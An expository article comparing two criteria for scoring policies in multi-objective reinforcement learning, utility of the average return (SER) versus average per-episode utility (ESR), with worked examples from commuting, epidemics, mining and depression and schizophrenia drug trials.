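# Utility of the average outcome or average utility per episode: choosing the criterion for a multi-objective reinforcement learning application

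## Two ways to score a policy with several objectives

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In the standard version, the reward at each step is a single number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses a list of numbers instead, one for each thing the user cares about. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a wind farm whose operator wants a lot of power and little wear on the turbines, but cannot maximize power and minimize wear at the same time. Keeping the objectives separate preserves information that a single number would lose, but if one way of running the farm yields more power and another causes less wear, the rewards alone do not settle which is better. Somebody has to supply a rule that turns the list into one score. When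 results vary from run to run, that rule can be applied either before or after averaging over the runs, and the order can change which option scores highest.

Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2021), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs*, describe a commuter who wants a short, comfortable trip. The commuter's *policy* is the rule for choosing which transport to take and when to change route, given what the commuter knows at each point. An *episode* is one complete run of the policy, here a trip from door to door. The rewards for speed and comfort during the trip add up to the *vector return*, G, which has one number per objective. A trip with G = (0, 2) earned nothing for speed and two points for comfort.

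The *utility function*, u, turns such a vector into one number for how good the outcome is for the user. Ropke and colleagues give the example of a commuter who wants speed and comfort in equal measure, with utility u(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂. A trip that scores zero on either objective therefore has zero utility, however well it does on the other.

Now suppose the policy produces (0, 2) on one day and (2, 0) on the next. The average outcome is (1, 1), which has utility 1. But each trip has utility 0, so the average utility is 0. The commuter's routine counts as tolerable if we average the outcomes before applying the utility function, but every trip counts as a failure if we apply the utility function first.

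### The definitions

Scalarised expected returns (SER) is the criterion that averages first and applies the utility function to the average:

SER = u(E[G])

Expected scalarised returns (ESR) is the criterion that applies the utility function to each episode's return and then averages the results:

ESR = E[u(G)]

E[·] is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes of an episode, weighted by their probability. "Scalarised" means "turned into a single number", and the two names give the order of operations when read from right to left. Published versions of both formulas usually build G with a discount factor, a number below one that shrinks later rewards. The formulas here omit it because it doesn't affect the order of averaging and scoring, and the arithmetic is easier without it.

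SER depends only on a policy's average outcome vector, so two policies with the same average get the same score, even if one gives the same outcome every episode and the other varies widely. ESR depends on the full distribution of outcomes. It is also possible to average over N episodes before applying the utility function u, which gives a criterion that equals ESR at N = 1 and, if the episodes are independent, approaches SER as N grows. Applying u to the reward at every time step gives what *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) calls returns of scalarised rewards (RSR).

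### The four-state example

The standard illustration of the difference comes from Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. An agent starts in state A and has two actions. Action 1 leads to state B or state C with equal chance, and action 2 always leads to state D. State B pays (3, 0), state C pays (0, 3) and state D pays (1, 1). Utility is again the product of the two objectives. (In the original the payments recur for ever under discounting, which multiplies every return by the same constant and leaves the order of the scores as it is.)

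| | Possible returns | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | (3, 0) or (0, 3), equal chance | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 |
| Action 2 | (1, 1) always | (1, 1) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |

SER favours action 1 and ESR favours action 2, and both calculations are correct. Over a hundred episodes, action 1 yields about 150 units of each objective and action 2 yields 100, so a user who can pool units across episodes is better off with action 1. But each individual episode of action 1 has zero utility.

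The two criteria can still disagree when no payoff is zero. Suppose the weaker objective receives a small positive payoff c, so that action 1 yields (3, c) or (c, 3). The ESR of action 1 is then 3c, so action 2 still has the higher ESR as long as c is below one third. The SER of action 1 increases with c, so action 1 still has the higher SER.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example without any zeros, where the utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two objectives. Of three available actions, the first and third have utility log 9 and the middle one has log 16. A policy that tosses a coin between the first and third has an SER of log 25, the best available, but its ESR is still log 9. Under ESR, the middle action is best. Returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) reproduce these scores. With these returns, the coin toss has an average outcome of (5, 5), which never occurs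 in any single episode.

### When the two criteria agree

If the utility is linear, i.e. a weighted sum such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, then SER and ESR are equal for every policy, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. With weights of one half each in the four-state example, action 1 has a utility of 1.5 whether it ends in B or in C, and its average return also has a utility of 1.5. A designer with a linear utility can therefore ignore the choice of criterion and use ordinary single-objective methods on the weighted reward. The practical guide by Hayes and colleagues gives the example of objectives that are quantities of goods to buy or sell on an open market, where prices supply the weights.

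The criteria also agree, whatever the utility, when a policy's return does not vary between episodes, because the average return is then the return itself, as with action 2 above. This condition depends on the policy as well as the environment. In the example of Kim and colleagues, the environment adds no randomness, and each action taken alone scores the same under both criteria. The scores differ only when the policy tosses a coin to choose an action. The choice of criterion can therefore matter even in a deterministic simulator if the policy may randomise.

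Outside these two cases, the two scores will generally differ, but the ranking of policies may be the same. If one policy leads by a wide margin and the two scores differ only slightly, both criteria will select it. So a designer has reason to ask how large the difference is likely to be and which score will be higher.

### The direction and size of the gap

Jensen's inequality shows which score is higher when the utility function is concave or convex. A concave function bends downwards, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. If a straight line joins two outcomes on the curve, the average of their utilities lies on the line, and the utility of their average lies above it on the curve. The same holds for any spread of outcomes, so with a concave utility ESR never exceeds SER. A convex function bends upwards, so its curve runs below the line and ESR is at least as high as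 SER.

A user with a concave utility loses something whenever results vary from episode to episode, and ESR counts this loss while SER ignores it. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopts ESR for this reason, to avoid policies that look fair on average but are unfair in every episode. Each objective in its setting is the reward of a different person. In its example, a policy gives everything to one of two people, with outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally likely. Welfare, measured as the square root of the product of the two rewards, is 0.5 for the average outcome but 0 in every episode. A rival policy with a welfare of just under 0.5 in every episode scores slightly lower under SER and much higher under ESR.

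*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a convex utility, x₁² + x₂², and two lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). Lottery 1 gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chance. Lottery 2 gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. Lottery 1 scores higher under SER, 18 to 12.02, but lottery 2 scores higher under ESR, 19.4 to 19. The rare 10 adds a lot to lottery 2's score when squared, and averaging before squaring removes most of that.

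The difference E[u(G)] − u(E[G]), which is ESR minus SER, has a name: the Jensen gap. Mishra (2026), in *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian*, notes that it is zero for linear functions and widens as the curvature or the spread of outcomes increases. A second-order Taylor expansion makes this quantitative. Write μ for the average return and approximate u near μ by its value there, plus a linear term in G − μ, plus a quadratic term. On averaging over episodes, the linear term vanishes, because deviations from the mean average to zero. The quadratic term remains:

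ESR − SER ≈ ½ tr(H Σ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of u at μ, which describes how u curves there. Σ is the covariance matrix of the return, which contains the variance of each objective and how much each pair of objectives varies together. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single objective, the formula reduces to half the second derivative times the variance.

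The approximation is exact for the lotteries because their utility contains only squares and so has no higher-order terms. Every diagonal entry of H is 2 and the rest are 0, so the gap equals the sum of the two variances. That sum is 1 for lottery 1 (19 − 18) and 7.38 for lottery 2 (19.4 − 12.02). The gap is larger for lottery 2 because its outcomes vary more, and a convex utility rewards variation under ESR.

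The product utility is neither concave nor convex, so Jensen's inequality doesn't determine whether the ESR or the SER is larger. The ESR minus the SER is exactly the covariance between the two objectives. In the four-state example the covariance is −2.25, because whenever one objective is high the other is zero. If action 1 instead gave (3, 3) or (0, 0) with equal chance, the average return and hence the SER would be the same, but the ESR would be 4.5. So it matters a good deal whether bad results on one objective tend to coincide with good results on the other, and a designer can't tell this from the averages alone.

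The formula is only approximate when the utility is not quadratic. For the coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) under logarithmic utility, it gives a gap of −0.64, but the true gap is log 9 − log 25, or about −1.02. The formula uses only the curvature at the average, and the logarithm curves far more sharply near 1 than near 5. Mishra identifies logarithms and exponentials as functions for which a single curvature figure is too crude, and bounds the error in the one-objective case by the largest third derivative, divided by six, times the average cubed distance from the mean. For several objectives, *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties* (2017) contains a lemma showing that the gap lies between half the total variance times the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian anywhere in the range of outcomes and half the total variance times the largest.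 The eigenvalues are the curvatures in the flattest and steepest directions, with their signs. If the utility has a step, such as a fine for arriving after nine o'clock, it has no second derivative there and the approximation doesn't help. The simplest remedy is to run the policy many times, keep every vector return, and compute both scores from those returns.

### The original rule of thumb, and the default

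The size of the gap does not settle which score to maximise. The 2014 survey by Roijers and colleagues offered a rule of thumb for choosing. SER is appropriate when the policy will run many times *and* return accumulates across episodes, for instance because the same person uses the policy each time. ESR is more appropriate when the policy will run only a few times *or* return does not accumulate, for instance because each episode serves a different person.

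Accumulation here means that good and bad episodes offset each other for the same person or organisation. In the four-state example, a user who runs action 1 a hundred times and can store the proceeds ends up with plenty of both objectives. If a hundred users each run it once, each ends up with plenty of one objective and none of the other, and the balanced average across users helps none of them. The commuter is a harder case. The same person makes the trip every day, but it isn't clear that a fast, miserable trip on Tuesday makes up for a slow, pleasant one on Monday. The survey presents the rule as intuition, without a derivation or a threshold for how many runs count as many.

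Most of the field has used SER anyway. Roijers and colleagues called it standard in the literature and knew of no work on multi-objective decision processes that used ESR, although they thought ESR suited many real problems better. Seven years later, the practical guide still described SER as the most common criterion and ESR as badly understudied in reinforcement learning, but noted that ESR is more common in game theory. Mertens and colleagues (2026) call SER "perhaps the most prevalent" approach. *FairDICE* (2025) describes multi-objective methods as typically applying utilities to expected returns. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies how many samples a learner needs, also uses a concave function of expected returns.

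Designers often do not know the utility function when training starts. They usually compute a set of policies whose average returns are not dominated by one another, and let the user choose later. Ropke and colleagues point out, for games, that working with expected vectors and leaving the utility for later already commits the designer to SER, the utility of the average outcome.

ESR is also awkward to optimise. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. This split fails when a nonlinear utility is applied to the whole episode, because the best next action depends on the rewards already collected. Suppose the utility is the product of the two rewards, and the system has collected (3, 0) and can add either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Adding (0, 1) raises the utility from 0 to 3, while adding (1, 0) leaves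 it at 0. If the system had collected (0, 3) instead, (1, 0) would be the better choice. The system therefore has to track its accumulated rewards as well as the current state. SER is also difficult to optimise under a nonlinear utility, because the value of an action depends on the policy's overall average. However, Kim and colleagues cite an existing method for learning SER policies from a fixed dataset, and found none for ESR before their own. A designer who uses an off-the-shelf nonlinear multi-objective method will therefore usually be maximising SER, even if nobody has checked that it suits the application.

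## How many episodes are averaged before utility is judged

The main argument for SER is that many policies run repeatedly. Over a long series of episodes, good and bad results even out, and the user ends up with close to the average vector return per episode. The utility of that average is then the utility the user gets. Mertens and colleagues describe the underlying assumption as having enough time for the expected returns to materialise. A criterion between ESR and SER helps show how much time that takes and what can stop the returns from evening out.

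### The N-episode criterion

Suppose the user judges the results after N episodes, by the average return per episode. Write G₁, …, G_N for the vector returns. The N-episode criterion is the expected utility of their average:

J_N = E[u((G₁ + … + G_N) / N)]

At N = 1, J_N is E[u(G)], which is ESR. If the episodes are independent and have the same distribution, their average return converges to E[G] as N grows, by the law of large numbers. If u is also continuous, the utility of the average converges to u(E[G]), which is SER, and the expected utility J_N does too as long as the returns are bounded. If u has a jump exactly at E[G], such as a fine that applies just above the expected travel time, the averages keep landing on both sides of the jump however large N is, and J_N need not approach SER.

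Take action 1 of the four-state example, which pays (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal chance. After N episodes, the score is the average of the first objective times the average of the second. Multiplying this out gives the average of N² products, each pairing the first objective from one episode with the second objective from the same or another episode. A pair from the same episode contributes 0, because one of the two numbers is always zero. A pair from different episodes contributes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 on average. The share of pairs that come from different episodes is 1 − 1/N, so

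J_N = 2.25 (1 − 1/N)

Action 1 scores 0 at N = 1, 1.125 at N = 2 and 2.025 at N = 10. Action 2 scores 1 at every N, so action 1 is already ahead at two episodes. But the score of 1.125 is an average across users. Half of the users who pool two episodes get one of each payoff and a utility of 2.25, and the other half get the same payoff twice and a utility of 0.

The preferred option also changes at a small N in the previous section's other examples. Under logarithmic utility, the coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) scores 2.71 at N = 2, still below the 2.77 of the sure (4, 4), but 2.91 at N = 3. Under the convex utility x₁² + x₂², the ranking of the two lotteries reverses at N = 2, when lottery 1 scores 18.5 and lottery 2 scores 15.7.

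There is a general formula behind these numbers. Averaging N independent episodes divides the covariance matrix of the return by N, so the approximation for the gap between ESR and SER also shrinks by a factor of N:

J_N ≈ SER + (ESR − SER) / N

The formula is exact for quadratic utilities, including the product. A designer who has estimated both scores for two candidate policies can use it to find roughly how many episodes the user must average before the ranking changes.

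### One long episode is still one episode

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) find the same 1/N rate in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, which studies problems where the score depends on how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. If the rewards depend only on the state and action, the vector return is a weighted sum of these visit frequencies, so the N-episode criterion is a special case of their setting. For a convex cost whose curvature is at least c in every direction, the expected cost of the frequencies averaged over K independent runs exceeds the cost of the expected frequencies by at least c/(2K) times the total variance of the frequencies, so the gap cannot close faster than 1/K.

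Their paper also corrects an earlier suggestion by Mutti and colleagues that the number of runs stops mattering when each run is infinitely long. In their counterexample, the system moves at random from its starting state to one of two other states and stays there forever. The cost is the sum of the squared visit frequencies, which is low when visits are spread evenly. With an even choice and a discount factor of 0.9, the cost is 0.82 for one run, 0.62 for two, and 0.415 for the expected frequencies. Making the run longer doesn't help, because a single run reaches only one of the two states. If the system keeps returning to every state, luck does average out over one very long run. So a designer can't assume that luck averages out over a million time steps without checking whether early events fix what happens later.

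A finite number of episodes also makes the policy harder to learn. According to Santos and colleagues, Mutti and colleagues showed that a policy based only on the current state may then not be the best one. The user's earlier results affect what is most useful next, so the policy may have to remember them.

### Correlated episodes

The argument so far assumes that the episodes are independent. Suppose instead that with probability r a single coin toss decides every episode of action 1, and that otherwise each episode has its own toss. The correlation between any two episodes is then r. When there is one shared toss, the user gets (3, 0) every time or (0, 3) every time, and utility is zero however many episodes there are. The score becomes

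J_N = 2.25 (1 − r)(1 − 1/N)

The same formula holds for any other source of correlation, as long as every pair of episodes has correlation r. More episodes now only help up to a point:

| Correlation r | Limit of action 1's score as N grows | Smallest N at which action 1 beats action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.575 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 1.0125 | 82 |
| 5/9 or more | 1 or less | never |

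When r is above 5/9, action 2 is better at every N. SER still gives action 1 a score of 2.25 because it uses only the average return per episode, which does not change with the correlation.

For any quadratic utility, the N-episode score is SER + w (ESR − SER), where w = r + (1 − r)/N, provided the correlation r between episodes applies to all objectives alike. We can read 1/w as the effective number of independent episodes, which never exceeds 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, a million episodes are equivalent to only ten independent ones. In the four-state example, action 1 needs an effective number above 1.8.

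Episodes can also be negatively correlated. A company that chooses which of two production lines to run each day can alternate between them, and the results balance after two days. A mixture policy, which picks a line at random every morning, takes longer. An operator who controls the order of episodes can therefore get close to SER much faster than the formula for independent episodes predicts.

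### An epidemic plan runs once

Although an epidemic plan covers millions of people, it makes more sense to treat the national outcome as a single return and set N to 1, which is ESR. The country goes through the epidemic once, and if the virus spreads faster than expected, it does so for everybody. If we treated each resident as an episode, and the correlation between any two residents' outcomes were 0.5, ten million residents would be equivalent to about two independent episodes.

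Published work on COVID-19 has generally not done this. In *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*, Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to find ways out of the Belgian lockdown of spring 2020, trading off hospitalisations against lost social contacts. They sought the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on one. They define it by expected returns, which suits a user who follows SER, but the front they plot consists of the returns of single stored runs. They then ran each policy several times and compared the average return with the return they had asked for. The average shortfalls were small on their normalised scale, but by their conversion they amount to roughly 1,000 to 3,600 more hospitalisations than expected, depending on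 the version of the model. A government will experience only one run, so it would also want to know how far a single run can stray from the average.

Two features of their model make the runs more alike than real epidemics would be. First, the randomness in the stochastic version comes from individual infections and recoveries, and it mostly cancels out in a large population. The paper notes that the possible next states are similar to each other. Second, the model's parameters are fixed at the means of the distributions that epidemiologists had estimated from data. The simulation therefore omits uncertainty about the virus itself, which would affect every resident in the same direction. Drawing new parameters for each simulated epidemic would include that uncertainty, and the two criteria could then differ by much more.

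The length of the episode also matters. Some of the learned policies lifted restrictions before the epidemic had died out, and hospitalisations began to rise at the end of the summer. The simulation stops there, so these policies' totals stayed low. If the plan will run only once, no later episode will capture the further hospitalisations, so the simulated episode has to be long enough to include them.

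Chen and Zilka (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, use a simulator whose random fluctuations are proportional to the size of each group, such as infected or quarantined people. These fluctuations don't cancel out in a large population, so the simulator includes a kind of randomness that the whole population shares. To approximate the Pareto front, they collect 20 runs and keep those that no other run dominates, which is neither SER nor ESR. Suppose one policy leads to 10,000 or 30,000 infections with equal chance, at the same economic cost. If both outcomes occur among the 20 runs, only the one with 10,000 infections stays in the set, so the front shows what the policy achieves in a lucky run.

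The criterion can also be chosen implicitly. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) aims to minimise overall long-term cost and, according to Reymond and colleagues, combines the objectives with linear weights. For any given weights, SER and ESR agree. But the method produces a set of policies, and the paper describes choosing among them as arguably beyond the scope of data-driven methods. A minister making that choice may well have nonlinear preferences, for instance because hospitals have a fixed number of beds. If the minister sees only the expected cost of each policy, the choice will follow SER by default.

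### Deployments that end early, and gains that compound

Averaging over N episodes assumes that all N take place. Suppose that action 1 in the four-state example also has a 2% chance, each time it runs, of ending the deployment, because the machine breaks beyond repair or a regulator shuts down the operation. Over a planned 100 episodes, action 1 then runs about 43 times on average and collects about 65 units of each objective, while action 2 runs all 100 times and collects 100 units of each. Yet the average return per completed episode is still (1.5, 1.5) for action 1 and (1, 1) for action 2, so SER computed from these numbers is higher for action 1. Treating the whole deployment as one long episode corrects this, because the return then includes the rewards lost when the deployment ends early. Since the deployment happens once, N is then 1.

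Hayes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about water reservoirs, where later good years cannot make up for a flooded town. They argue that designers should not consider a random policy with some chance of opening the dam gates and draining the reservoir, even if its other outcomes are optimal.

The argument from repetition also assumes that returns add up, but they multiply when an operator reinvests the proceeds of each episode. Suppose that a risky policy multiplies the operator's capital by 1.8 or by 0.5 with equal chance, and a safe one multiplies it by 1.05. The risky policy has the higher average factor, 1.15. But one good and one bad episode together multiply the capital by 0.9, so after 100 episodes with 50 of each, the operator has about half a percent of the original capital. The safe policy multiplies the capital by about 130 over the same number of episodes. About 18% of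 operators who follow the risky policy for 100 episodes end up with more than they started with.

Repetition does produce a reliable average here, but it is the average of the logarithms. The logarithm of the final capital is the sum of the logarithms of the individual factors, so the law of large numbers makes the growth rate per episode converge to E[log X], where X is the factor in one episode. This has the form of ESR with a logarithmic utility. For an operator who reinvests everything and cares about the typical long-run result, many repetitions are thus an argument for the per-episode criterion. (An operator who cared only about the expected final amount would still prefer the risky policy, because a few enormous successes pull up the average.)

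### Totals, averages and Samuelson's bet

The law of large numbers applies to averages. As the number of episodes N grows, the spread of the average shrinks, but the spread of the total increases. Repeating a gamble many times therefore need not make it more acceptable to a user whose utility depends on the total.

The economist Paul Samuelson made this point in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He had offered a colleague a coin-toss bet that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets, on which the chance of losing money overall is about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson showed that this is inconsistent with maximising expected utility for anybody who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the series could lead to. Such a person would refuse the hundredth bet whatever had happened in the first 99, and so would prefer 99 bets to 100.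 By the same reasoning, they would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

A utility of −exp(−0.005x), where x is the total gain in dollars, meets Samuelson's condition, because extra wealth multiplies every utility by the same constant and leaves the preferences unchanged. Refusing the bet has utility −1, while one bet has an expected utility of −1.008 and a hundred bets have −2.29. If we apply the same function to the *average* gain per bet, as the N-episode criterion does, two bets score −0.89 and the score rises towards −0.78 as the number of bets grows, so the person should accept any series of two or more. Judging the average gain of a hundred bets is like taking a one-hundredth share in each, so the stakes are a hundredth of those in playing a hundred full bets.

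A designer who justifies SER by repetition should therefore ask whether the user's utility applies to the average or to the total. The choice doesn't affect the ranking of policies when utility is the product of two objectives or the sum of their logarithms, because multiplying both objectives by N multiplies the product by N² and adds a constant to the sum. It can change the ranking when utility is exponential or depends on a fixed threshold, such as a cash reserve that must not run out.

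The colleague could reasonably reply that Samuelson's condition is very demanding, since most people who refuse a bet today would accept it if they were richer. Benartzi and Thaler's *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (1995) considers someone who weighs a loss two and a half times as heavily as a gain of the same size. This person refuses one bet, which is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25 to them. Two bets together yield $400, $100 or −$200, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = +25. This doesn't contradict Samuelson's theorem, because after winning the first bet the person would gladly take the second, which can no longer lead to an overall loss. The theorem doesn't apply to the four-state example for the same reason. A user who has accumulated nothing prefers action 2, but a user who already has (3, 3) prefers action 1, by 18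 to 16.

The answer depends on how often the person evaluates their results. Someone who does so after every toss, and feels each loss separately, will refuse all hundred bets. The N in the N-episode criterion is therefore the number of episodes the user averages before judging the result, which can be much smaller than the number of times the policy runs.

### Repetition without pooling

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé attach two conditions to SER: the same user can run the policy many times, and the average over those episodes determines the user's utility. They point out that a commuter may meet the first condition but not the second. The number of days the commuter works does not affect whether the second condition holds.

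Hayes and colleagues give a version in which the criterion for the same commute depends on the employer. They recommend SER if the employer is flexible and accepts occasional lateness as long as the commuter is usually on time, because early days compensate for late ones. They recommend ESR if the employer fines each late arrival. Suppose the commuter leaves home 45 minutes before work starts. The train always takes 40 minutes, while driving takes 25 minutes on nine days out of ten and 75 minutes on the tenth. Driving is the better choice with the flexible employer because it takes only 30 minutes on average. With the strict employer, driving leads to a fine every ten days, while the train never does.

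The flexible employer example is ambiguous. If the employer adds up minutes over the month, arriving 20 minutes early on most days offsets arriving 30 minutes late on a few. But an employer who wants people to be "usually on time" may count late days instead. Early arrivals then don't offset late ones, and one minute late counts the same as an hour. This employer cares about the share of late days, which comes from scoring each trip as late or on time and then averaging. The criterion is therefore ESR, even though the employer is lenient and the commute is repeated daily.

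Sometimes only one objective accumulates across episodes. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé describe a person who has to gather fish and wood for an evening feast, where grilling one fish takes two pieces of wood. Tossing a coin to decide whether to spend the whole afternoon on fish or on wood does well under SER and has zero utility under ESR. If the person held such a feast every week, the wood from one week would keep until the next, but the fish would not. A week with only wood followed by a week with only fish would then allow a feast in the second week, but in the reverse order the fish would spoil. Neither criterion describes this, so the designer would have to include the stored wood in the state and make the episode span several weeks.

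### Mining, video processing and traffic lights

The literature has a few standard examples of applications that suit SER, but how well each one fits depends on what the user actually pools.

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé use the example of a mining company that extracts several resources and supplies them to customers, so the average amount of each resource matters. This is the strongest of the examples because ore can be stored. A company that needs two metals in equal amounts for an alloy can mine one this week and the other next week. The relevant N is the number of episodes between deliveries, and the four-state example suggests that a few may be enough if the episodes are independent. They may not be independent, since a poor vein affects every shift that works on it. If the company sells each metal on an open market, its utility is close to linear, and the choice of criterion makes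 little difference.

Mertens and colleagues describe a company that runs video-editing jobs on its servers and cares about average power consumption, throughput and latency (the delay before a job finishes). Power and throughput fit SER well. The electricity bill covers the total over thousands of jobs, so it doesn't matter if one job uses more than its share. Latency fits less well because a customer waiting for a slow job gains nothing from another customer's fast one. If the contract sets a deadline for each job, the company has to score latency job by job, and it may need a criterion that treats the objectives differently. Because the jobs share hardware, one slow job can also delay those behind it, so the delays are correlated.

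The traffic-light example is weaker. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) classifies a traffic-signal controller as an SER problem because it runs repeatedly and must handle traffic consistently well. As with the commuter, repetition alone does not justify SER. The need for consistency is an argument against it, because SER gives the same score to a junction that always causes a one-minute wait and one that alternates between no wait and two minutes. If long waits are disproportionately bad, because drivers run red lights or queues block the next junction, the designer should score each episode separately. A city that only cares about the total fuel burnt at the junction over a year has a better case for SER.

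Cassimon and colleagues also suggest that a benchmark in which a submarine searches for treasure could move from ESR to SER if the treasure locations were random. Random locations make the returns vary, so the two criteria can then give different results. But the right criterion still depends on whether the submarine's owner pools the treasure from many dives.

*Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) still appeals to repetition, choosing SER to model agents in "repeated interaction settings". In its game, players either keep their coins or put them into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor and shared equally. The utility raises the collective payoff to a power β, and Orzan and colleagues interpret a β below one as risk aversion. Suppose two players with four coins each always contribute, and the factor is 0.5 in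 half the episodes and 2.5 in the other half. Each player's collective payoff is then 2 or 10, with an average of 6. With β = 0.5, SER gives √6 ≈ 2.45, the same as a certain payoff of 6, while ESR gives about 2.29. Under SER, a player with β = 0.5 is therefore indifferent to this risk. The exponent still makes each additional unit of collective payoff worth less, but it no longer penalises variation between episodes, as risk aversion usually would.

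## When each episode affects a different person: medical treatment

A hospital may use one treatment policy on thousands of patients a year. An episode is one patient's course of treatment, and the vector return could record how far the symptoms eased and how well the patient tolerated the drugs. With that many patients, the hospital's average return is close to the expected return, which is the usual argument for SER. But each patient experiences only their own outcome. If one patient gets full relief with severe side effects, and the next gets no relief and no side effects, the second patient's comfort does nothing for the first, whereas a mining company can carry ore over from one week to the next.

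A treatment plan for a serious illness runs once per patient, so N in the N-episode criterion is 1, however many patients the hospital treats. Roijers and colleagues, in their paper on the expected utility of the return, and Hayes and colleagues both recommend ESR here because each patient's utility comes from their own outcome.

Recurring complaints are a partial exception. Somebody who takes the same drug for every migraine runs the policy repeatedly, and may judge a month of attacks as a whole. N is then the number of attacks that person has in a month, excluding other people's attacks.

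### Two hypothetical choices

The treatments in the table are invented. Relief and tolerability each run from 0 to 10, and a high tolerability score means few side effects.

| Treatment | Outcomes (relief, tolerability) | Average outcome | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Utility: the worse of the two scores* | | | | |
| A | (10, 0) or (0, 10), equal chance | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| B | (4, 4) always | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
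| *Utility: 1 if relief is at least 6 and tolerability at least 4, otherwise 0* | | | | |
| C | (10, 5) with 40% chance, otherwise (0, 5) | (4, 5) | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | (5, 8) always | (5, 8) | 0 | 0 |

In the choice between A and B, the patient's utility is the worse of the two scores, so unbearable side effects are as bad as no relief at all. A clinic that maximises SER gives A to everybody, and every patient gets a utility of 0, although B would have given each of them 4. As in the four-state example, B has the higher ESR whenever A's weaker score is below 4, not only when it is 0.

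ESR can favor the riskier treatment, as it does in the choice between C and D. Suppose the patient wants to return to work, and can do so only with a relief of at least 6 and a tolerability of at least 4. Treatment C makes this possible for 40% of patients, while D never does because its relief never exceeds 5. A patient with this utility should choose C, and ESR gives C the higher score.

SER gives both treatments 0, because C's average relief of 4 is also too low. If the designer breaks the tie by comparing averages, the patient gets D, which has the better average on both objectives. D scores at least as well as C under SER for every utility function that never falls when an objective improves. A Pareto front of average outcomes would therefore leave C out, and a doctor choosing from that front would never see the only treatment that can help this patient.

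SER can also be too high. If C worked for 60% of patients instead of 40%, its average relief would reach 6 and its SER would rise from 0 to 1, the highest possible score, even though 40% of patients would still get no relief.

Clinical researchers already use utilities of this kind. Depression trials often report a response rate, the share of patients whose symptom score fell by at least half. Each patient counts as one or zero, and the rate is the average of these values, so it has the form of ESR. But it covers only one objective. If half the patients in a trial respond and half tolerate the drug, the share who do both could be anything from none to half. To compute the ESR of a treatment, a designer therefore needs each patient's pair of outcomes, not just separate averages for benefits and side effects.

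### Learning treatment policies from drug trials

Some trials do provide such data for whole sequences of treatments. The researchers assign each patient to a treatment at random, monitor the results, and may assign a second treatment later. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010) considered how to learn a policy from these records when nobody knows how future patients will weigh symptoms against side effects. A policy that minimises only symptoms will tend to choose aggressive drugs, while one that minimises only side effects will tend to choose milder, less effective ones.

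They weighted the side-effect reward by δ, a number between 0 and 1, and the symptom reward by 1 − δ, and found the best treatment for every value of δ at once. To test the method's speed, they ran it on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,290 patients each, with three treatments at each of three decision points. They designed the datasets to resemble a simplified version of STAR\*D, a large depression trial. The slowest stage typically took about six seconds.

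*Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) uses data from real patients, taken from part of CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Most patients started on one of five drugs, chosen at random. At each monthly visit they could stop that drug and move to a second phase. Those whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms had a 50% chance of getting clozapine, a more toxic drug that doctors usually keep as a last resort, and otherwise got one of three others. Those who had stopped because of side effects got one of four drugs with equal chance.

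The researchers scored each patient on symptoms and on body mass index at the end of their time in the study. The best drug depended on the weights:

- At the start of treatment, olanzapine was best for a patient who cared only about symptoms, and ziprasidone for one who cared only about weight.
- After a first drug had failed to control symptoms, clozapine was best except for patients with a strong preference for controlling their weight.
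- After a first drug had caused intolerable side effects, quetiapine was never the best choice, whatever the weights and however severe the symptoms.

The analysis did not correct for missing data or measure uncertainty, so the reliability of these estimates is unknown. The estimates also depended on the choice of objectives. Quetiapine and perphenazine were never the best starting drug with two objectives, but when quality of life was added as a third, each of the five drugs was best for some patients.

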